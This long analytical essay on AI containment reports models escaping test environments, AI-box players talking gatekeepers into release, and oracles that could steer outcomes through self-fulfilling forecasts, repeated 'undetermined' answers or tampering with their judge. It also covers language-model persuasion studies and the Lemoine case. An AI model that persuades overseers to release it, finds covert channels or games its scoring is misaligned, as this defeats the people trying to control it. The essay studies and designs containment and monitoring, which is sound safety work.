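Suppose a system has 20 channels that nobody has listed, and one thorough search has a 1% chance of finding each one. A model that makes one search has an 18% chance of finding at least one channel. If the defenders first make 300 searches and close whatever they find, each channel has about a 5% chance of surviving (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so on average one of the 20 remains. The model's chance of finding an open channel then drops from 18% to about 1%.

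The result changes a lot if the model is better at searching than the defenders were. If it has a 50% chance of finding any given channel, it has a 39% chance of finding one that the defenders missed in all 300 of their searches. The calculation also assumes that the searches are independent. Copies of the same model probably look in the same places and miss the same things, in which case 300 searches would find fewer channels than the formula implies.

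The question became practical in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) and other reports described how research models at OpenAI found unplanned routes out of their test environments. These models were still in development, a stage Guillotine's assumptions leave out.

In August, OpenAI announced stronger isolation for any task that runs code written by a model. It set up its network controls so that breaking into one service would not be enough to reach the internet, and it began investing in using its own models to test these boundaries continuously. It also extended its monitoring, which it estimated would need about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. The company said the new security requirements had been very costly and delayed its research. Lampson had warned that enforcement might be burdensome, though he was thinking of a supervisor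 slowing down a program.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes a move to offline environments for training and testing its most advanced models. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that these models now work with a stored copy of the Web. The copy serves the same purpose as the one a supervisor makes to stop the tax program from signalling with a locked file. A live website can detect a model's visit, so the model's choice of page can carry a message, but nobody outside can detect which page it reads in a stored copy.

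OpenAI did not cut every connection. Kitson reports that the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some of its monitoring and testing needs access to outside systems. Total isolation was also impractical for Lampson's services, because the confined program needed outside help. Some of OpenAI's remaining connections instead serve the people watching the model.

OpenAI then told its strongest models to get past the new barriers. The models used hundreds of billions of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and found real weaknesses. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects it relies on and added systems for detecting covert channels. The weaknesses were in widely used software that many people had already examined, so searching with models clearly adds something to human inspection.

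OpenAI says that its monitoring now catches every attempt to get round its security, but that claim can cover only attempts that somebody knows about. The company also accepts that more powerful models may find weaknesses that are unknown today, and the defenders' search helps least against those. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, presents containment as one of several layers of defence, along with testing a model's alignment and watching its behaviour closely once staff begin to use it.

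## The AI-box experiment: persuasion through the permitted channel

Even a box with no hidden channels has to let answers out, and a person has to read them. Vinge and Chalmers both thought a clever enough AI could use its answers to persuade that person to release it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, turned the argument into a two-person game.

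Yudkowsky was arguing with people who wanted to keep a powerful AI on sealed hardware, with one text channel to its programmers. Some of them could not imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to make them release it. He offered to play the AI himself and to pay them if he failed.

### The rules

One player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who can release it. They type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to let the AI out; otherwise the gatekeeper wins.

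The first two games had no agreed rules except the minimum time and a promise of secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game. Under these, the AI player can lie, and can promise or threaten anything within the story, but can't bribe or threaten the real person. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to another question doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but doesn't have to be reasonable, and can drop out of character or go on refusing.

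Several rules help the AI player. A gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer has to accept that the AI has supplied one, and the AI player decides the result of any test of the cure. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can skip the week. The gatekeeper also has sole authority over the release and can't consult anyone.

In one respect, though, the game is harder than a real escape, because only a deliberate release counts as a win. If the gatekeeper accepted the AI's plans for a complicated machine, a real AI might get out by having somebody build it, but the AI player still wouldn't have won.

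### The results

Yudkowsky has reported five games, all of them as the AI.

| Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nathan Russell, March 2002 | $10 | Released |
| David McFadzean, July 2002 | $20 | Released |
| Carl Shulman | Thousands of dollars | Released |
| Russell Wallace | Thousands of dollars | Not released |
| D. Alex | Thousands of dollars | Not released |

In the first two games, Yudkowsky would have paid the gatekeeper if he had lost. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he played three more games. He stopped after two defeats, and wrote that he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He has said almost nothing about his method, except that he used no special trick and did it "the hard way".

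*AI Boxing (Containment)* reports that Justin Corwin also played, running 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself. It doesn't count his wins separately, but says that he and Yudkowsky both won release on "many - but not all - occasions".

In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), Tuxedage reported two victories, one as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. By the end of that year, Tuxedage had won two of five games as the AI. One of the three losses lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. Tuxedage charged $300 to play that game and would have earned $750 for a win.

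In datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), the gatekeeper describes being certain of winning and then giving in after about four hours. The players lived together but typed from separate rooms, and had no money at stake.

### What a few secret games can prove

Yampolskiy criticised Yudkowsky's games as "unscientific" and as designed to show that confinement is impossible. Yudkowsky had conceded much of the first criticism in 2002, when he called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". As for the second, he wrote on a mailing list that year that he wanted to refute people who thought nothing could persuade them.

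A handful of games can disprove the claim that no amount of talk could ever make a determined gatekeeper give in, because one genuine release is enough. But so few games can't show how often gatekeepers would give in. With three releases in five games, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

The money at stake may have mattered. Yudkowsky won both low-stakes games but only one of the three high-stakes games. Shulman, the gatekeeper who lost a high-stakes game, later said he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to hold out. The results fit his explanation but support it only weakly. If the stakes made no difference and three of the five games were going to end in release anyway, both low-stakes games would be among those three 30% of the time.

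The gatekeepers were also unusual. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated an AI box and could not imagine being persuaded. This made them suitable opponents for his argument, but they were already interested in the dangers of AI, and some may have found compelling arguments that other people would have ignored. Tuxedage chose the would-be gatekeepers who bid the most.

People may also not bother to report the later games when the result is dull. One reader of datawitch's account had won as the gatekeeper, as expected, and wondered how many others had done the same without telling anyone. Suppose gatekeepers win 90 games out of 100, but players report every release and only one in five refusals. Readers will then hear of 10 releases and 18 refusals, and conclude that the AI wins more than a third of the time.

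Secrecy makes this harder to judge. Yudkowsky wanted it because anyone who read a winning argument could claim it wouldn't have worked on them, even though a different one might have. Secrecy also protects the players. The gatekeeper in the 2024 game said things that datawitch would not want published, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without privacy.

Without a transcript, outsiders can't tell why the gatekeeper gave in. A gatekeeper who worries about AI might release it to convince the public that boxes fail, a motive that would not exist with a real AI. One reader suggested that a trusted third party could read the transcript and report only whether explanations like this one were true. After Tuxedage won as the AI, another forum member did something similar, reading the log and confirming that both players had followed the rules.

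The game also differs from the real situation in ways that could make a gatekeeper either more or less likely to give in. No gatekeeper believed that typing a few words would endanger the world, so they had little to lose by releasing the AI. But the AI player was only human and had a few hours, whereas a real gatekeeper might talk to a more capable system every working day. A real AI could also offer cures that work, which would be a much better reason to release it than a pretend cure in a game.

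Yudkowsky's game measures only whether the AI escapes, so a gatekeeper can win without learning anything from it. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* (2022), a post from a training programme for AI safety researchers, proposes a better experiment. A team of persuasion experts would play the AI. The gatekeeper would get a list of scientific questions, earn points for each correct answer obtained from the AI, and lose a large number of points if it escaped. Playing many games under different sets of restrictions would show how safe each kind of box is and how much useful work people can get from the AI inside it.

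### A message the customer asked for

When the tax program leaks data, the receiver is an accomplice who knows how the signal is encoded and is waiting for it. Nobody has authorised the message, so a supervisor can block it without depriving the customer of anything.

The gatekeeper is in the customer's position instead. When the conversation starts, the gatekeeper is not an accomplice and has no secret code. The AI sends plain text, all of it authorised, to the person who asked for it.

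None of this breaks a confinement rule. The AI can obey the ban on memory, avoid calling other programs and send nothing to its owner. It only answers its caller, which confinement allows.

A dishonest tax program could have used the same gap in 1973 by printing, below the tax figure, an instruction to mail a copy of the return to a certain address to claim a refund. A customer who obeyed would have sent the program's owner every number on the form, although the program itself had leaked nothing. This danger was minor when a program could print only what its author had written beforehand, since customers could warn each other. A language model can answer the customer's objections and try a different approach when the first one fails.

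Measuring the channel's capacity doesn't help much, because persuasion depends on what the words mean to the reader. Capacity limits how much an accomplice with a code can learn, but one letter may change the reader's mind when another with the same number of bits does not.

The gatekeeper's role also creates a problem for masking. Lampson let the customer decide what the program could send because the customer had good reason to protect the data. But a program that can influence the customer can influence that decision. A gatekeeper might agree to give an AI access to a scientific database for reasons the AI supplied, and even a supervisor that worked perfectly would then allow the access.

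Engineers can inspect a supervisor's code and sometimes prove things about it, but they can't do either with a human gatekeeper. Counting the gatekeeper as part of the supervisor therefore gives them little to work with, although it would logically save the analogy. Lampson required the customer to trust the supervisor, so a gatekeeper who gives in would be a fault in the supervisor. Babcock and colleagues treat the danger of a gatekeeper giving in as a separate one, listing social engineering beside information leakage and cyberattacks.

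### Trials of persuasion by language models

Since the first AI-box games, researchers have been able to test persuasion with real AI systems and many more people.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), ran short online debates with 900 people in the United States. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, and rated their agreement with the debate proposition before and after. In some debates, the opponent also received a few personal facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

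With those facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the other side's agreement. If the two would otherwise have been evenly matched, the model did better about 64% of the time. Salvi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4 and the human debaters when GPT-4 lacked the personal facts. They measured opinions straight after the debate, so they couldn't tell how long the change lasted.

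A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, appeared in *Science* later that year. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and control groups had no persuasive conversation with a model. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among those initially opposed.

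Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective instructions were to fill replies with facts and evidence. But the set-ups that persuaded people best tended to be less accurate, and in the most persuasive one about 30% of the model's factual claims were wrong.

Some of the effect lasted. When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original change remained.

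The two studies differ on whether personal information matters. In the debates, GPT-4 beat human opponents only when it had such information, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring the message added less than one point. Their result deserves more weight because their sample was far larger and they tested several ways of tailoring. It also makes Chalmers's precaution of keeping an AI ignorant of the people outside look less useful, because a model may not need much information about somebody to change their opinion.

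AI-box players, however, have had the impression that knowing the other player helps. Tuxedage advises people never to play against a friend, because a friend can tailor the arguments and arouse more sympathy. datawitch lost to a housemate. Knowing someone may matter more for persuading them to break a promise in a long private conversation than for changing their view of a tax policy.

People with strong loyalties change their views less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had models argue for candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposing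 voters by about 10 points.

### From an opinion to a broken rule

A participant loses nothing by moving an agreement slider from 40 to 56, but a gatekeeper who releases an AI breaks an explicit rule, probably loses their job, and may believe the result could be a disaster. A 16-point change in average agreement therefore doesn't imply a 16% chance of release. The chance might be zero if every gatekeeper started far from giving in.

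One trial comes a little closer, because its participants earned less if they were misled. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 1,242 people an online quiz and paid them for correct answers. A persuader tried to steer each person towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either another person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

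People chose the answer the model argued for about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, the model reduced people's accuracy by about 15 points and humans by about 8. So the model could persuade people to give answers that lost them money, at least when they were unsure. A gatekeeper told never to release the AI is sure of the rule, so the model would first have to make the gatekeeper doubt it.

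All these trials used models that their makers have since replaced, so current models may do better than these figures. But none of the trials tested trained staff under orders, and a better model might still fail to persuade them.

In a real case from 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine was testing LaMDA, one of the company's language models, and came to believe that it was sentient. According to *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, he shared confidential information about the model, invited a lawyer to represent it and complained about Google to a member of a congressional committee. Google then fired him.

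The post calls this accidental social engineering, since LaMDA probably had no plan to influence anybody. Lemoine's conclusion may have come more from his own beliefs than from the model's skill, and he didn't release LaMDA. Still, unlike any participant in the persuasion trials, he went from reading a model's output to breaking his employer's rules, to his own great detriment.

The comparison with prisons suggests the opposite. Another reader of datawitch's account observed that prisoners talk to guards every day and almost never talk their way out. Superhuman ability doesn't explain the difference, because the AI players were human too and some of them won. The difference is probably partly because guards can't legally release anyone and have colleagues who would notice an open door, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeeper works alone and has full authority.

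The risk of release also grows with the number of conversations. Suppose each conversation independently has a one in a thousand chance of ending in release, and a laboratory holds 20 a day. The chance of at least one release reaches 50% after about five weeks. A gatekeeper who is almost always reliable may therefore be adequate for a short test but not for a permanent job.

### Narrow questions and shorter conversations

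Many people who discuss the game object that no sensible laboratory would give one person both unlimited conversation with the AI and the power to release it. Lampson's transitivity rule, which lets a confined program call only trusted or confined ones, suggests a stricter arrangement. If nobody can fully trust the person who reads the AI's answers, the laboratory can confine that person too, by limiting what they see and what they can do in response.

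The simplest limit is to ask narrow questions. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* suggests multiple-choice questions whose answers many experts check slowly, or automated tests that report only a percentage. An AI that can only pick an option has little room to flatter or threaten anyone. But somebody still has to act on the answer, and a narrow question is useful only to people who already know the options.

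The post weighs the scientific value of each bit of information against the risk that it helps the AI manipulate someone. For highly capable systems, it concludes that a laboratory should remove researchers and tools for examining the model's internal workings unless their benefit is large, because each gives the AI another way to influence people. But these are also the people and tools most likely to notice that something is wrong.

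A laboratory can also avoid long conversations. Tuxedage's most powerful tactic relied on making the gatekeeper lose their sense of reality, which took time. Short sessions, a different reader each time and a model with no memory of earlier sessions would all make that tactic harder.

They would not end persuasion, because a single message can persuade too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with two of OpenAI's models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a fixed message of about 200 words. The fixed message therefore had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation, even though it was written without any knowledge of the reader's objections.

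Waiting before acting may help more. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage, later reconsidered and no longer stood by the decision, describing it as more like a temporary phase of wanting to let the AI out. If the release had required a second confirmation a week later, the AI would probably have stayed in the box. The political trials also suggest that more than half of a change in opinion fades within a month.

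A delay is risky when the AI's advice is urgent. *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists a tactic that exploits this risk, in which the AI predicts a disaster and, after the disaster happens, says it could have prevented it if someone had let the AI out. Gatekeepers who remember one such prediction may not want to wait out the next delay.

### Several readers, and readers without the key

Yudkowsky's rules forbid a committee, but he suggested one as a variant others could test. A committee can make release far less likely. Guillotine requires five of seven administrators to agree before restrictions are loosened. An AI with an independent 10% chance of persuading each administrator would persuade at least five about once in 5,700 attempts.

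The calculation changes if one person can do harm alone, for example by smuggling out a file or building something from the AI's plans. With seven readers, the chance that at least one gives in is 52%, compared with 10% for a single reader. Adding people therefore makes the box safer only if no one can do anything dangerous without the others' agreement. This is why the 2022 post can recommend collective decisions and also warn that every additional reader is another possible point of failure.

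The readers' decisions are also unlikely to be independent, because the readers may have similar training and read the same text. If one conversation in a hundred contains an argument that would convince anybody in their profession, the committee will fail at least that often, however many members it has. Choosing members with different backgrounds reduces this problem. Letting the AI talk to them separately adds another, because it can tell each of them something different, including that the others have already agreed. One of Yudkowsky's untested variants allowed secret conversations of this kind, which members could report to each other truthfully or falsely.

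The last defence is to let only people who never talk to the AI release it. A reviewer who became convinced that the AI deserves its freedom could then only argue for its release. This is closer to how a prison works, and it removes the weakness that Yudkowsky's game exploits, which is that the person talking to the AI can also release it.

Denying reviewers the authority to release an AI doesn't stop its argument from reaching the people who have that authority. Reviewers write reports for those people, and a persuaded reviewer, as a colleague with no apparent motive, may make the AI's case more convincingly than the AI could. Reviewers can also go outside the organisation, as Lemoine did, although he had no authority to release LaMDA. A laboratory could limit reviewers to filling in a form, but it would then lose most of what they had learned.

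Even a perfect separation protects only the decision to release the AI. People box an AI because they want to use its answers, so somebody outside must be free to act on them. If the AI recommends a drug or software and the reviewers approve it, the recommendation affects the world while the AI is still in its box.

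## The question-answering AI limited to a few bits: unknown aims

The answers people need from a boxed AI don't have to be long. *Thinking inside the box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to control an oracle, or question-answering AI, including letting it reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

Limiting the oracle's answers to a few bits resembles Lampson's restriction on the form of the bill, and the same arithmetic firmly limits how much the oracle can say. But what it could gain by its answers depends on its aims, which may be unknown to everyone outside the box.

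### What three answers can carry

A choice among three answers carries log2 3, or about 1.58 bits, so 100 answers carry about 158 bits, which is little for a spy. Leaking the tax program's nine-digit taxpayer number would take 19 answers. Leaking a page of 2,000 characters would take about 10,100 answers, or more than sixteen months at 20 questions a day.

These figures assume that the oracle can give any answer to any question. If people eventually find out whether each "yes" or "no" was right, an oracle that wants to keep their trust can't use wrong answers as signals. But it may still be able to say "undetermined" when it knows the answer, because people can rarely prove that it knew. It then has two safe choices for each question, the true answer and "undetermined", so 100 answers can carry up to 100 bits.

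Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that limiting an oracle's output like this would slow down manipulation. An oracle limited to 1.58 bits per answer needs a great many answers to convey what a persuasive speaker can say in one sentence. But they thought the oracle could still steer people through the content of its answers, for example by repeatedly answering "undetermined".

Suppose a laboratory asks an oracle about twelve possible drugs and gets "undetermined" every time. The staff may decide that the oracle needs more data and connect it to a medical database, or they may give up on the drugs. Either way, the answers change what the laboratory does, even if the oracle would have said "undetermined" about any drug. In that case the answers carry zero bits, and a supervisor looking for a hidden signal would find nothing.

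### A leak with no secret and no receiver

Lampson could define a leak because he knew what the dishonest service wanted and whom it was working for. The supervisors of an AI with unknown preferences know neither. If a company asks its oracle whether to build a second data centre, "yes" would serve an AI that stood to gain from more computing power, while "no" would serve one that expected the new building to house its replacement. Nobody can tell from the answer whether the oracle chose it to serve its own aims. Checking whether the data centre made money would not settle the question, because a correct answer can also serve those aims.

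The oracle may not need an accomplice to receive a signal either. When it recommends a data centre, the company builds it.

Some worrying aims look harmless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a question-answering system called Scientist AI, considers an oracle that aims to make its predictions as accurate as possible over the long term. Such an oracle would have a reason to make the world more predictable. If a shop owner asked it which products to stock, its advice might lead to dull but steady sales, because steady sales are easy to forecast.

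The people running the box can limit what an oracle could achieve, whatever its aims, or they can try to control those aims. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents one design of each kind.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from a deliberately pessimistic model, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and chooses whichever output brings it the most reward. At least one possible output, *e*, would eventually lead people to release the oracle, and release brings the maximum reward, so the oracle outputs *e*.

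The low-bandwidth oracle would still prefer to escape, but it can't, because it has to pick its answer from a list L that leaves out *e*, the answer that would let it escape. One way to make the list is to estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and allow only messages shorter than K.

It also needs a reason to pick a good answer. If L is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week, the reward for naming company *o* could be

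R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the named company's rank at the end of the week. With five companies, the AI earns 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second best, and 0 for the worst. The answer carries at most log2 5 bits, or about 2.3.

The reward doesn't need an objective measure. To find out which of several research projects deserves money, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and another project picked at random. The funders can later judge for themselves how much better the oracle's choice turned out, and reward the oracle accordingly.

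People act on the oracle's answers, though, and this can move share prices. Suppose company A would have had the best week if the oracle had given no answer, but company B is so small that a recommendation alone would double its share price. The oracle earns the full reward by naming B, and B's shareholders get a windfall.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". They add a blank answer to the list and require that

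the answer with the highest expected reward if the oracle gives the blank answer = the answer with the highest expected reward when people hear it

The question about shares fails this condition because A is best if the oracle stays silent and B is best if it speaks. A question about next week's weather passes. To apply the condition, the person asking must know roughly how the answer will affect the outcome. For an open question in economics or politics, working that out may be as hard as answering the question.

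### The counterfactual oracle

A self-fulfilling forecast helps to make itself true. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer. If it is 10%, they invest little and the chance really is 10%, but if it is 90%, they invest heavily and the chance really is 90%.

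Suppose the oracle's trainers score it by the usual squared error, with F = 1 for success and F = 0 for failure. For a forecast *o*, the penalty is (F − o)². When the forecast p makes itself true, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This gives an expected penalty of 0.09 for a forecast of either 10% or 90%. The oracle scores the same whether the company thrives or fails, so it can act on any preference of its own between the two without worsening its score. But if a forecast of 0% would frighten off every investor and finish the company, that forecast would be perfectly accurate and carry no penalty, so an oracle that cares only about accuracy would do best by ruining the startup.

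Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle removes this incentive by paying only for answers that nobody reads. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides what happens to the answer. Usually the oracle shuts down with no reward, and then people read what it wrote. But occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, an event called an erasure. An automatic judge keeps the answer, waits to see what happens, and scores it. The reward is

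R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is the score, here −(F − o)².

To see the effect on the startup, suppose that one answer in 100 is erased and that the company has a 30% chance if nobody hears a forecast. In the erasure cases the expected penalty is

0.3(1 − o)² + 0.7o² = 0.21 + (o − 0.3)²

which is smallest at o = 0.3. A forecast of 0% now earns a penalty of 0.30 instead of zero, because the investors never see it and the company's chance stays at 30%. In the other 99 cases the reward is zero whatever the oracle says. It can no longer gain by ruining the company, so it says 30%.

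Under any "proper" scoring rule, meaning one that gives an honest estimate the best expected score, the AI's best output is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The AI also gains nothing from a message that would persuade a reader to open the box, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads the message.

The draw has to come after the answer. Paul Christiano makes this point about a similar scheme for labelling training data in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the learner can't predict which cases will become training cases, it can't treat them differently from the rest. An oracle that could predict the draw would have no reason to answer honestly when people were going to read its answer.

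### Forecasts for a world that nobody lives in

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When a forecast was published, a company earned 70% of the profit it would have made otherwise, plus 60% of the profit the network had predicted. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased instead of published, and its error on those fell to zero.

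The network's published answers were still inaccurate, because publishing a forecast changes what the company earns. If a company would have earned 6 without a published forecast, the network forecasts 6, and the company then earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The design therefore loses some accuracy in exchange for safety, and it loses the most where forecasts have the most influence.

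Heitzig thinks this makes the counterfactual question the wrong one. The asker knows that once they read the answer, they will no longer be in a world where nobody reads it. But asking for a forecast that will still be true after publication brings back the startup's problem, because several forecasts qualify and the oracle can choose among them.

Heitzig's remedy is for the oracle to report a range, using a rule fixed in advance that leaves it no choice of answer. Under fairly mild assumptions, the range runs from the value with no forecast to the value people would reach by publishing a forecast, asking again, and repeating this until the answer stopped changing. For the company above, the successive answers are 6, 7.8, 8.9 and so on, rising to 10.5, so the oracle would report "6 to 10.5". Whichever number in the range investors act on, the profit also falls in the range. However, a range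 is less precise than a single number, and the rule helps only if the oracle follows it.

Imaginary conditions can cause a mathematical problem too. A conditional probability is one probability divided by another, and if the condition is impossible, this becomes zero divided by zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that any answer then fits, so a hidden aim could influence which one the AI gives. Telling an oracle to assume that nobody will read its answer could have this effect if its data rule that out. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle avoids the problem because its answers are sometimes erased before anyone reads them.

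The erasures must be genuine, which is expensive. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work and the system erases the answer, somebody must still give patients the treatment so that the judge can score the forecast. In 2019 Armstrong offered prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, and a sample question in *Contest* was about choosing a research team. If the answer were erased, the organisers would have to pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them.

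The people asking also can't put the question to a second oracle if they lose the first one's answer. The first oracle could predict that they would do so, and its forecast would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

### What both designs assume about training

Both designs depend on the oracle maximizing only the reward for its current answer. A low-bandwidth oracle that took later rewards into account could give a series of individually harmless answers that were dangerous in combination.

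Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with two oracles. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. But if they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit when somebody reads it.

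The counterfactual oracle also needs a judge that it can't tamper with. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) restates the design in terms of ordinary machine learning. Dai at first thought such a judge would be fairly easy to build, because it only has to compare two numbers. Alex Turner objected in the comments that the judge is a physical machine and the system would still be looking for ways to hack it, so securing the judge raises the same problems as boxing.

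Dai's reply turned from the judge to the oracle's learned aims. One trained model might aim to make its forecast match the outcome, while another aims to make the judge report a match. As long as neither has a chance to tamper with the judge, they behave identically and can't be distinguished by their scores. Even the first model could make its forecast match by changing the outcome. Dai concluded that training would have to produce "a rather unnatural kind of agent", one that reasons as if it had no influence on the outcome even when it does.

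Participants also disagreed about whether training tends to produce a model whose aims extend beyond the current answer. One described a training method that scrambles a model completely whenever it fails and leaves it unchanged whenever it succeeds. Although each decision to scramble is based only on the latest answer, the model that survives a long run is likely to be one whose behaviour also makes success in future rounds more likely. Another participant replied that most standard methods, which adjust a model gradually to improve its score on the current case, are known to optimise at least roughly for that score alone. A third thought that a far-sighted model might still emerge if far-sightedness were simpler to learn.

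The reply about standard methods is reassuring about what training rewards, but it doesn't establish the finished model's aims, which are what the argument from unknown aims concerns.

The low-bandwidth design is safer if training goes wrong, because an oracle limited to three answers can give only those three, whatever its aims. The counterfactual oracle's answers can be any length, since that design relies on the oracle having no motive to misuse them. A laboratory could combine the two designs by rewarding a three-answer oracle only when its answer is erased, but it would then face the drawbacks of both.

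Using several counterfactual oracles creates another gap. When the system erases one oracle's answer, people may still be reading another's, and that answer can influence the outcome used to score the first oracle. Each oracle could therefore help the other score well. The discussion of Dai's post describes a case that doesn't require the oracles to cooperate. If several firms build separate oracles to forecast the same share price, each oracle learns from periods when its own forecasts were hidden but its rivals' were not, and self-fulfilling forecasts can return. To prevent this, the firms would have to hide their forecasts at the same times.

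### Training an oracle to have no aims

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, part of their work on the Scientist AI idea, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to avoid having to contain a system with unknown preferences. They describe earlier work as trying to contain a superintelligence that was already complete. They propose to train the system inside the box instead, so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all.

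Their predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Nothing that happens after people use its answers feeds back into that round of training, so training never favours a version of the predictor because of what its answers brought about. A dangerous version could still turn up by accident, and they bound the chance of this:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group that scores about equally well before training has its effect. C is the largest factor by which training can accidentally multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied the share by a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

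Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require a predictor to make many wrong judgements that fit together, and that C is small because training has no signal pointing towards harm. These are reasons to expect small numbers, not measurements, and parts of the design exist only as requirements. The bound also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

When several forecasts would each come true, they have a separate, ordinary program choose among them by written criteria that people can inspect. Heitzig would rather there were no choice to make. Either approach would give supervisors some of the insight into the system's aims that Lampson had with the tax program, but they could rely on it only as far as they trusted the training.

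### Resetting after each answer

Modern oracle designs keep Lampson's ban on memory. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, every question goes to a fresh instance of the system, and the same question always gets the same answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design shuts down the counterfactual oracle before anyone reads its output.

Lampson's ban protected the customer's data, and erasing the memory erases the data. Scientist AI's designers instead want to stop a system from building up a picture of its own situation and pursuing hidden aims over many answers. But those aims may be part of the trained model, in which case every fresh copy has them. A model disposed to say "undetermined" about a certain kind of drug will do so every time, even if it remembers none of its earlier answers.

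Questions can also restore information that the reset removed. If a researcher includes the last 20 answers as background with each new question, the oracle recovers up to 32 bits of its earlier output. The Scientist AI proposal recognises that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the wording of a question, and advises people not to mention the AI in their questions. That advice is awkward to follow when the question is whether to trust the oracle's last answer.

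Continued learning also conflicts with a strict reset. Dai's version of the counterfactual oracle keeps learning so that it can adapt as the world changes. Each adjustment leaves a trace of past cases in the model, which is a kind of memory. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by saving new observations for a later round of training, but their predictor gradually goes out of date.

Resetting the AI between questions still makes long schemes harder, and it takes little effort. It works best when the questions are unrelated and nobody passes the earlier answers along.

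### Confinement without knowing the aims

Not knowing a program's aims is also a reason to limit its possible answers, because the limit holds whatever those aims are, as it does for the bills in Lampson's scheme. The three-answer oracle can send no more than 1.58 bits at a time whether it is friendly, hostile or indifferent. The safety of the counterfactual oracle and Scientist AI, by contrast, depends on having the right theory of what training does to a model's aims, and it is hard to look inside a model and check.

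This is a strong argument for the limit, which still holds even if every assumption about motives is false. But the argument goes too far if it treats the limit as enough. Lampson's rules could also deliver an answer safely without a theory of motives, but only because he had already decided that the customer could safely receive it. With an oracle, the difficult part is deciding whether the person who gets the answer can safely receive it.

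People can sometimes judge whether a question is safe to ask without knowing the oracle's aims. Before asking, they consider what they would do on hearing each possible answer, supposing that the oracle had chosen it to hurt them. If a mathematician asks whether a proof contains an error and will check the proof anyway, none of the possible answers can do much harm. For other questions a single wrong word could be disastrous, but people can at least learn that in advance.

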